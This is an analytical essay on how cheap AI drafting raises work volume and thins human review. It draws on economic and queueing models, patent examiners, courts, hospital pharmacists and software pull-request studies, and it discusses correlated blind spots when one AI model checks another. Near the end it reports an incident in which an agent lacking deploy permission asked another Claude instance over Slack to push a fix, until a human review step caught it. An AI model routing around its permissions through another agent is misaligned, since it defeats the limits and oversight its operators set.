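Catalini and colleagues build unpaid losses into a theory of the whole economy. In their model, an organisation automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. A person can then afford to verify the result only if this costs less than a verification budget, B, the most that the organisation will pay for safety. The cost of verification is

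wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lets a reviewer judge the work without waiting that long. But experienced reviewers also charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their efficiency, verification becomes more expensive. The model fits the early spread of AI in chat and image generation, where people could judge the output in seconds.

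When verification costs more than B, the organisation may still deploy the work unchecked, which is profitable if its share of the losses from a failure is less than the cost of checking. It keeps the savings while the rest of society bears the remaining risk. Catalini and colleagues add that some of the benefit of verification goes to other firms, which learn from the resulting tools and precedents, so each firm has a reason to leave verification to others.

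In their extension of the model, firms choose the budget themselves. They choose a larger one when they have to pay for more of the harm, which agrees with the formula for h*, and when they deploy more AI agents. The second result is compatible with the hypothesis that growing volume thins review, because the firm pays for B once and it improves checking across the entire deployment, as a monitoring system would, whereas the firm pays for reviewer time again with every decision. Higher volume therefore makes shared checks more worthwhile while leaving less reviewer time for each decision.

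One shared cost of this kind is finding out whether an AI system needs checking. If an error costs $10,000 and reviewers cost $150 an hour, checking stops paying once fewer than 0.25% of drafts contain an error. By Lijo's method, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this threshold takes about 1,200 checked drafts with no errors. At 37 minutes each, those checks take 740 hours. An organisation with 500 decisions a year would need more than two years to collect the evidence, while one with 100,000 could do it in a week if it had the reviewers. Elastic demand may therefore help an organisation learn when it can safely check less.

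### Does checking stay expensive?

Catalini and colleagues expect unchecked work to spread because verification stays expensive. They accept that better tools could make verification cheaper, and that firms will use AI to check AI. But they argue that the AI that drafts the work and the AI that checks it will share blind spots. They include a penalty for this, which they assume is much larger than 1 but don't estimate.

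*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, provides some evidence that checking costs far more than drafting. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while an AI agent needed over 20 cents to check it, more than 100 times as much. But an organisation's choice depends on how the cost of a check compares with the loss it prevents, and 20 cents is trivial next to the $20 that human review costs in the example.

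The cost of some checks in programming has already fallen sharply. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tested freely available models on Dafny, a programming language whose software proves whether code meets its specification. Two models succeeded on 82% and 91% of tasks when they were given the method's formal signature and repeated attempts at repair. The paper suggests that this is several thousand times cheaper than expert work. Models given only a plain-language request mostly failed. A proof also establishes only that the code meets the specification, so a person may still have to check that the specification is right.

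Most office work has no such proof. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which concerns scientific research, argues that the gap between generating and checking varies. The time a check takes depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the researcher knows and the consequences of a mistake. Better models can help with checking, but they may also produce more connected material or lead researchers into fields they know less well.

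The amount of review needed also depends on the AI tool's design. *The Checking Problem* (2026) examines tools for regulated firms. With a plain tool, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to skip, so they had to check all of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they needed to check only 49%, and errors stayed within the agreed limit in 17 of 20 configurations. In the example, that would cut the cost of review from $20 to $9.80, about the same saving as halving review, and at ε = 2 volume would still grow about 2.5-fold. An organisation under volume pressure may therefore have a much safer way to save the same money. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and was the only setup that exceeded the error limit.

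Models do share blind spots, but the extent can be measured. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

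Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for that share. If two models wrongly accept a fraction p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.25, about the study's average for the models' written answers, both would accept 2.1%. Using both models still helps, since the better one alone would accept 5%. But an organisation that treats the two checks as independent will underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about four, and if it sets its human review by that estimate, it will check too little.

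## When reviewers cannot be added as fast as work arrives

Gan's formula shows how growing volume reduces the share of outputs that anyone checks when reviewer hours and machine checks stay as they are. Gan uses κ for the hours that one human check takes. In the last section κ meant the effectiveness of review, and it will mean that again below, so here h stands for the hours per check:

Gan's formula treats reviewer hours as fixed, which is realistic for the first weeks or months after drafting becomes cheap. Given more time, an organisation may find more reviewers.

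### A conference that found more reviewers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can count both submissions and reviews. Gan finds that reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper got three reviews in 2019 and has had about four since 2021. From 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author who had registered to review, so more submissions also brought in more reviewers.

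Coverage therefore held up through a twelvefold increase in volume, which counts against the hypothesis. The effect on depth is less clear. The average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, fell to 425 in 2024 and was 439 in 2026. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, but most of that fall had happened by 2023, too early for AI drafting to explain much of it. Multiplying the number of reviews per paper by their average length gives about 1,230 words of review per paper in 2019 and 1,710 in 2026.

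Word counts are a less reliable measure of reviews now that reviewers can have AI write them. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. Excluding those, each paper had about three reviews, as in 2019.

Gan also compares review scores with the citations that papers later received. Between 2019–2023 and 2024–2025, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.55 to 0.38 for papers built on proofs and from 0.56 to 0.37 for papers built on benchmark results. Reviewers may have become worse at recognising good papers, but recent papers have had little time to collect citations, which would weaken the correlation anyway. The similarity of the two falls is more informative, because the formula predicts the same strain on both kinds of paper. A conference could check many benchmark results by re-running the code, but ICLR doesn't,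 so m is close to zero for both.

Few organisations can copy ICLR's solution, which relies on authors who are already qualified to review and want their own papers accepted. Hospital patients can't supply the radiologists to read their scans. A software team is closer to the conference, since programmers can review each other's changes. But a programmer who uses AI to submit ten times as many changes doesn't have ten times as many hours for reviewing.

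### Waiting for a reviewer

Outputs that reviewers can't get to may wait instead of going out unchecked. Bartolucci and Vivo model this as a queue for a single team's attention. The team reviews each AI draft for r hours. With probability p an error escapes and the task comes back later as rework, which takes μ hours on average. The human time per task is therefore

r + pμ

In their example, review takes half an hour, errors escape in 15% of drafts, and each escaped error takes about 2.3 hours to put right. The total is 0.85 hours, compared with one hour for doing the task by hand. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before the team starts on one is

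ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average human time per task

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and c² is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of its mean. The first factor makes queues grow sharply near full load, rising from 1 when the team is busy half the time to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. This happens because a team with little slack takes a long time to recover from a cluster of arrivals.

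Uneven task times also lengthen the queue. By hand, c² in the example is only 0.10. With AI it is 1.25, since most drafts need half an hour and a few come back for hours of repair. The formula gives these average waits:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait by hand (hours) | Wait with AI drafts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.76 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
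| 1.10 | grows without limit | 13.8 |

When the team has plenty of spare capacity, AI lengthens the wait even though it saves 15% of the human time per task. AI shortens the wait only when more than 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

Bartolucci and Vivo hold the number of arrivals fixed and leave the response of demand to later work, but their example shows that a small increase in demand can cancel the time saved. A team that handles 0.9 tasks an hour by hand cuts its average wait from 5.0 to 3.1 hours by adopting AI. If the lower cost then brings in 10% more tasks, the wait returns to about 5 hours, and if it brings in 22% more, the wait rises to 13.8 hours. The team would keep the shorter queue if demand were saturated. With elastic demand, growth would probably stop before the worst case because long waits discourage people from submitting more work.

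AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand, however fast the AI drafts. In the example, this holds as long as errors escape in fewer than about 21% of drafts. The team must also use AI for enough of its work. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, it must use AI for at least 61% of them for the queue to stop growing. At 1.2 tasks an hour, the team can't keep up even if it uses AI for all of them.

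### How a queue changes what reviewers check

A reviewer who spends another ten minutes on one draft delays everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo treat that delay as the price of reviewer time, θ. It equals the cost of an hour's waiting, times the number of tasks arriving per hour, times the extra wait per task when the team spends one more hour on each. This price can rise within one team even if nobody's pay changes, whereas in the last section it rose because organisations competed for a limited number of hours.

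Reviewers in the model can see roughly how risky a draft is. They check it only if its chance of containing an error is above

π* = θ ÷ (κK)

where K and κ are, as in the last section, the loss from an escaped error and the effectiveness of review. The price θ depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how long reviewers spend on each draft, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of θ that fits both.

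Two workflows receive the same number of drafts, but one receives more risky ones. The riskier mix raises θ from 0.43 to 1.32 and raises the threshold for review from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error therefore gets about 26 minutes of review in the original workflow and none in the riskier one. Reviewers let more doubtful work through when more of it arrives. Each minute they spend on one draft delays the others, so they aren't being careless.

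This comparison changes the risk of the work but not its volume. The last column of the table below gives the results of the same equations if volume rises by a third and the mix of risks stays the same.

| | Original workflow | Riskier drafts | A third more drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per hour | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Price of reviewer time, θ | 0.43 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| Risk threshold, π* | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
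| Share of drafts reviewed | 75% | 90% | 54% |
| Average review per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Drafts with an escaped error | 9% | 32% | 22% |
| Share of time the team is busy | 50% | 62% | 52% |

Higher volume alone raises the threshold almost as much as riskier work does, and it cuts review per draft by about two thirds. The team is barely busier, because shorter reviews offset the additional drafts, so a manager who only tracked how busy the reviewers were would probably miss the change. Coverage can also be misleading, because it rises in the riskier workflow, where few drafts look safe enough to skip, even though each draft gets less review on average.

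The size of these effects depends heavily on the example's assumptions. It assumes that about 40% of the original drafts contain an error, and that an escaped error is only as bad as delaying one task by four hours. Reviewers would check much more if escaped errors were much worse. But the example shows that a higher volume of work can lead reviewers to check less well before a team runs out of time.

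### Patent examiners with less time

The models rest on the assumption that less time means a worse check. Patent examination provides some of the best evidence for this, because the American patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study the effect of review time, following about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

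The study compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, which removes the effect of lasting differences in leniency between examiners. The table gives the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in grant rates across all fields.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per AI application | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
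| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 |

Halving examiners' time was associated with a grant rate 18.6 percentage points higher, or about 10 points higher once Frakes and Wasserman separated out years of experience. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. Under American law, an examiner who can't state a reason to refuse a patent must grant it, so mistakes tend to favor granting. Any review process that approves work unless someone objects could have the same bias.

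Examiners' greater authority to sign off on their own decisions doesn't fully explain why grant rates rose with promotion. Only the two highest promotions increased that authority, but grant rates rose at the lower ones too. Examiners also didn't pick easier cases as they were promoted, since supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a technical field.

Showing that the additional patents were mistakes is harder. When a promotion had cut the examiner's time, inventors who received an American patent were less likely to obtain protection for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. If examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, as Frakes and Wasserman assume, these results mean that time pressure led examiners to grant invalid patents.

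The office had kept its time allotments for each grade and field largely unchanged since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010, so growing demand didn't cause these cuts in time. More recently, growth in the workload has led to longer waits. The USPTO, the American patent office, counted 576,103 unexamined applications in 2020 and 837,928 in January 2025. Over about the same period, the wait for a first decision grew from 14.8 to 20.5 months.

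Patent examiners still face time pressure even though the queue has grown. In focus groups for *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, nearly 50 examiners described putting the number of applications they finish ahead of the quality of their reviews. The GAO had noted the same emphasis in 2016. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) reports that the office has concentrated on shortening the wait. People who want faster decisions can therefore push examiners toward less thorough reviews even while the official hours stay the same.

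### Courts flooded with other cases

Courts provide a more direct test of the effect of volume. After the September 11 attacks, the American government sped up deportation cases. From 2002, tens of thousands of immigration appeals reached two federal appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, and raised their caseloads by more than 40%. Other circuits saw little change. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) is a study of what happened to civil appeals unrelated to immigration.

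Both courts that received the surge of immigration appeals began to overturn lower-court decisions in civil cases less often. The courts hadn't caused the surge, and the immigration appeals came directly from a government agency, so the appeals couldn't have changed the civil cases by crowding the trial courts first. The Second Circuit had also overturned fewer decisions a few years earlier, when five of its thirteen seats were empty, so a shortage of judges seems to have had the same effect as a surge of cases.

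Shay Lavie, another legal scholar, used the same data as Huang but found that only the Second Circuit reacted by reversing fewer civil cases, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*. The Ninth Circuit changed its procedures instead, with slightly fewer dissents and slightly more published opinions. Some of the missing reversals may also have been unnecessary, since a lower reversal rate isn't a direct count of errors.

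Still, the Second Circuit result matters for AI because the surge in one category of cases also affected cases in other categories. If a company's AI-drafted changes take up its senior reviewers' time, changes that people wrote may get less attention too. A study of only the AI-drafted changes would not measure this effect.

### Workload and error in hospitals

Hospital pharmacists check doctors' medication orders, nearly all of which are fine, so their job is quite like approving AI drafts. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, studied 50 pharmacists who verified 1,887,751 orders in a year and found that the error rate rose with the number of orders each pharmacist handled per shift.

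Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* (2015) reports that pharmacists made 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when they verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 with 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 with more than 400. Part of that rise reflects the larger number of orders. If pharmacists averaged 150 orders in the lowest band and 300 in the middle one, errors per order rose by about 64%. But the study includes only 92 errors, which staff reported voluntarily. The per-shift figures also imply a much higher error rate than the study's overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, so their exact size is doubtful.

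Workload may start to have an effect only above a certain threshold. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, used the records of 82,280 seriously ill patients in 83 German hospitals to study how the share of occupied beds in a department affected deaths during the first week. They found no effect up to 92.5% occupancy, but above that level mortality rose quickly. About 17% of the patients experienced such crowding, which accounted for one in seven of their deaths.

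According to Kuntz and colleagues, this happens because hospitals have reserves to use first. Managers ask for overtime, hire temporary staff and cancel planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder. Once these reserves run out, staff cut corners even with very sick patients, and stress makes them more prone to error. A threshold would help explain why earlier research on crowding and mortality had produced inconsistent results, since a study of mostly uncrowded wards would find no effect.

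Crowded wards may look more dangerous than they are, because when beds are short, doctors may send healthier patients home early, which leaves a sicker group behind. Kuntz and colleagues adjust for this statistically, but no such adjustment is certain to work. The patients needed treatment as well as checking, so the 92.5% figure shouldn't be applied to code review or insurance claims.

Staffing additional hospital beds only when a department fills up saved as many lives as staffing them permanently, at 43% lower cost. Sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would have prevented 34% of the deaths from high occupancy without any new beds. Teams that review AI work could similarly share reviewers if their busy periods don't coincide and the reviewers understand each other's work. This would help with temporary surges, but not if AI raises every team's workload at once.

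### Training new reviewers

Hiring adds capacity slowly because new reviewers work more slowly than experienced ones and take up some of the experienced reviewers' time. In the patent office, a GS-7 examiner has 45.1 hours for an AI application that a GS-14 examiner must finish in 23.4, and a more senior examiner has to review the junior's decisions. If that review took five hours per application (an invented figure), a new examiner would add only about 41% as much capacity as an experienced one. Early promotions usually come within a year and later ones often take longer, so a recruit needs several years to reach the top grade. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that hiring raises capacity linearly at best, while the workload can compound.

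AI might also reduce the number of people who ever become good reviewers. Gan assumes that people learn to judge work by doing it themselves when they are junior. If AI takes over that work, organisations may hire fewer juniors, and those they do hire may get less practice. The number of senior reviewers then follows

seniors next year = (1 − d) × seniors this year + new seniors from the juniors hired L years ago

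where d is the share of seniors who leave each year. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior reviewers, loses 3.3% of them a year and replaces them with 33 newly qualified people. If it halves its junior hiring today, nothing happens to the number of seniors for L years. The number then drifts down towards 500, and gets halfway there after about 21 more years. With L at ten years, the profession would still have 750 senior reviewers three decades after the cut.

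This delay makes the problem easy to ignore and slow to reverse. Gan adds that each senior might also become less skilled. That would be stronger evidence for the theory than a drop in the number of seniors, which any cut in junior hiring eventually causes, whether or not practice teaches judgement.

There is some evidence that junior hiring has weakened. Gan cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment at companies that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other companies. These companies hired fewer juniors and didn't dismiss more. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, and often disappears,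 once they account for remote work.

Gan's test on American survey data found no effect on young workers' employment, though the survey can't detect people who never entered an occupation. Gan acknowledges that the effect on reviewers remains untested, because the juniors who have missed out since 2022 would not yet be senior. Juniors may also learn to judge work by checking AI drafts, in which case fewer hours of hands-on production would do less harm than Gan's model predicts.

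Elastic demand could slow this decline even though it makes reviewers scarcer in the short run. If AI cuts human drafting time per output by 90% and volume grows tenfold, people still do as much drafting in total, and juniors can still learn from it. If volume barely grows, about nine tenths of that practice disappears. Saturated demand would then put less strain on today's reviewers, but fewer juniors would learn enough to replace them. The training benefit of elastic demand depends on organisations giving the remaining drafting to juniors, and they might prefer to give it to a few experienced people with AI tools.

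## Software: more code and thinner human review

When a programmer opens a pull request, the site that hosts the code shows which lines the change would add and remove, and automated tests run on the change. A colleague then reads it, comments on any lines that look wrong, and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once it is approved, someone merges it into the product.

Recent growth fits the view that demand for software is elastic because many possible uses were once too expensive. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. In about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. If people were running out of worthwhile things to build, they would probably turn to less valuable tasks. But the tools also improved during those months, which lets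 people attempt harder work regardless of demand.

Some AI-written code also replaces code that people would have written anyway. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that the monthly number of pull requests written without AI fell after June 2025 in public projects that had adopted agents. Counts of agent activity therefore overstate the growth in total volume, and none of these figures measures ε.

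### A company that tried to double its output

The most detailed record of review under growing volume comes from He and colleagues' study of a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them.

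By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

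Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives the following numbers for every 100 pull requests before the target.

| | Before the target | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

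People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before (211 compared with 89), yet the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold.

The number of reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra work got a quick approval or went elsewhere. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so even a review of the same length had to cover more code.

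Review fell short because each author's output doubled, and hiring more people didn't close the gap. Volume rose 3.1-fold and output per developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of active authors must have risen about 1.5-fold, as fast as the number of reviewers.

Waits at the company also grew longer before it settled on less review. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth in volume. He and colleagues conclude that the company caught up by letting work bypass detailed human review, since the reviews themselves hadn't become faster. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

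Human-written changes also seem to have received less review. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The comparison is weaker towards the end of the period, when about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label. The apparent loss of review for human-written changes resembles the Second Circuit's treatment of civil appeals during the surge in immigration cases.

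### Volume pressure, or pressure from a target?

The growing volume of code seems to explain the company's thinner review better than a wish to save money does. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, or about $19 per pull request, and its staff did more human reviews in total.

However, an internal target, not a market price, drove the volume. The target counted pull requests only once they had merged, so anyone trying to meet it had a reason to want quicker approvals, even if the company's customers wanted no more software than before.

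The target alone can't explain the growth. He and colleagues found that output barely changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. The average pull request also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Easier production clearly mattered, though the target may have encouraged people to adopt the tools.

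The increase in pull requests reflects the officer's target and the company's hiring, not customers' responses to a lower price, so it can't be used to calculate the elasticity of demand. A company can set an ambitious target even in a saturated market. The calculation would put ε near 1.5, because each pull request took about half as much developer time as before and the company produced 3.1 times as many.

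Comparing newer and older code repositories within the company could provide a better test. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The same target applied to both. If having more code to review reduces human review, it should have fallen further in the newer repositories. If growing trust in AI reviewers is the cause, human review should have fallen by similar amounts in both, unless people trusted AI reviewers more on newer code.

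### Did quality fall?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

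These measures leave out outages, undiscovered bugs, and code that has become harder to maintain. Comparing AI-labelled changes with others also can't detect any harm that thinner review did to both. Less reassuringly, developers' bug fixes rose 2.6-fold as they adopted AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all their pull requests, and the data don't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

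The test of later fixes could also miss an important difference. After 45.5% of changes, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, mostly for reasons unrelated to the change. The reported difference of 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78) implies a margin of error of about two points either way.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used a narrower definition in *Who Finishes the Job?*, which studied popular public projects. They looked for later fixes to the same files within 30 days, then had human annotators and an AI judge decide whether each one repaired the earlier change. Of the merged agent-written changes, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. Over the same period, the verified rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, agent-written changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix compared with human-written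 ones. The difference between the two verified rates would fit inside He and colleagues' margin of error.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects, and reached a different conclusion. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most differences weren't statistically significant. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result is somewhat more convincing because they compared changes within the same projects and verified the fixes, but it rests on only 169 fixed changes. Neither result shows whether more human review would have caught the faults.

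Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports worse outcomes in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). The report compares periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. With high use, 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review, human or AI, and the median time in review rose more than fivefold. These changes are in the same direction as He and colleagues' findings, but some of the figures are inconsistent with each other. Incidents per pull request reportedly rose 243% and monthly incidents 58%, which would require the number of pull requests to fall by more than half, yet merges per developer rose 16%. The percentages probably come from different groups of teams, so they are weak evidence of how large the effects are.

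### Public projects seem to show the opposite

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in mid-2025, over half of merged agent-written pull requests in public projects had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to near the rate for changes written by people, about 14%. Volume was growing during this period, so the hypothesis would predict a rise.

Other studies of public projects appear to contradict this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. The findings differ mainly because that paper's data end in mid-2025. *3100 Opinions* also found that most agent-written changes merged around that time had no human review.

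Studies also differ in what they count.

| Source | Pull requests | Whose review counts | Share without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All at one company, April 2026 | Any human | 32% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Merged, agent-written, early 2026 | Any human | Close to 14% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agent-written, all projects | Human or AI | 61% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agent-written, projects shared with people | Human or AI | 29% |
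| Duma and colleagues | Written by people, same projects | Human or AI | 35% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, person working with an agent | Any human except the author | 79% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, agent with its own account | Any human except the author | 2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, written without AI | Any human except the author | 20% |

In the 61% figure, a review by an AI tool counts as a review. Most of the reviewed changes had only AI reviews, so about 84% of all agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review. But many of these pull requests came from projects that appear only in the agent data. In projects where the sample also included pull requests by people, humans helped review about the same share of agents' changes (30%) as of people's (31%).

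Another source of disagreement is how to classify the person who starts the agent. If a programmer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it, one researcher may call that a review and another may call it an author approving their own work. *3100 Opinions* reports that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the person who started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on that classification.

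This probably also explains much of the contrast in Gao and colleagues' figures. Some agents, such as Devin, submit changes from their own accounts, so anyone who looks at one counts as an outside reviewer. When programmers submit an agent's work under their own names, their own reading of it doesn't count as outside review. But some of the contrast looks real. Among people with no earlier code in a project, merged changes made with AI closed in about four hours on average, compared with nearly four days for those made without it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may mostly be easy tasks.

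Public projects can also turn work away, which the company with the target was less likely to do. Maintainers merged only 55% of the pull requests that agents submitted from their own accounts. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. *The Final Bottleneck* describes a project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. Review coverage of merged changes can recover if maintainers merge fewer of them, even when nobody has more time to review.

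### More coverage with less depth

In the shared projects that Duma and colleagues examined, a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. Without these and commands to other automated systems, agent-written pull requests averaged 0.43 human comments and human-written ones averaged 0.74, so people discussed agents' changes less even though coverage was equal.

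Individual reviewers also seem to become more lenient towards agents over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in roughly the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. Line-by-line comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

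The agents may have improved, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They favour habituation as the explanation, partly because approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with calendar time, and because approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects. But a reviewer can also learn from experience that a particular agent is reliable, so this evidence doesn't prove habituation.

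The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect this was mostly waiting, since longer reading would usually produce more comments. A growing backlog would fit the hypothesis, but they have no record of each reviewer's total workload. Reviewers could also have started reviewing agents' changes last because they trusted them.

These results are compatible with the rise in coverage. Yu and colleagues studied reviews that took place, while *3100 Opinions* measured how many changes were reviewed. A project can start requiring someone to approve every change at the same time as its reviewers start approving faster.

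### How Anthropic reviews its own code

AI developers are an important case because they adopted coding agents early and use them to build the next models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the gain in useful work is less clear. In January, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by AI (Fortune, 2026). If a colleague had spent 20 minutes reviewing each one, the review would have taken about 16 hours.

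*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes how Anthropic changed its code review after most developers were running several agents at a time and human review had become the bottleneck. Anthropic began to reserve human review for regulated or truly critical code. It sorts its code by risk, requires strict human approval for some entire codebases, and lets AI reviewers approve changes elsewhere. Staff later check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward riskier ones.

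This is close to the last step of the hypothesis, since a shortage of reviewers led the company to review a smaller share of its output. It also shows that a company can choose which changes get less review. If the risk tiers are accurate, the average review per change can drop sharply while the most dangerous changes are reviewed as fully as before.

*Anthropic's Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more traditional process, in which the AI reviewer comments on nearly every pull request and approval is "still a human call". This and Clinton's account could both be accurate, since he is describing the company's whole process and this describes one product. In both accounts, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. That number includes comments by AI, so it doesn't measure how much human review remains. The share with substantive human comments,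 broken down by risk tier, would be much more useful.

Clinton also gives an example of why the remaining human checks matter. After a model upgrade, an incident-investigation agent without permission to deploy fixes asked another Claude instance over Slack to push one. A human review step caught the attempt. Anthropic concluded that it should limit what agents can access, including other agents, rather than rely on their instructions.

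### How often people approve what an agent wants to do

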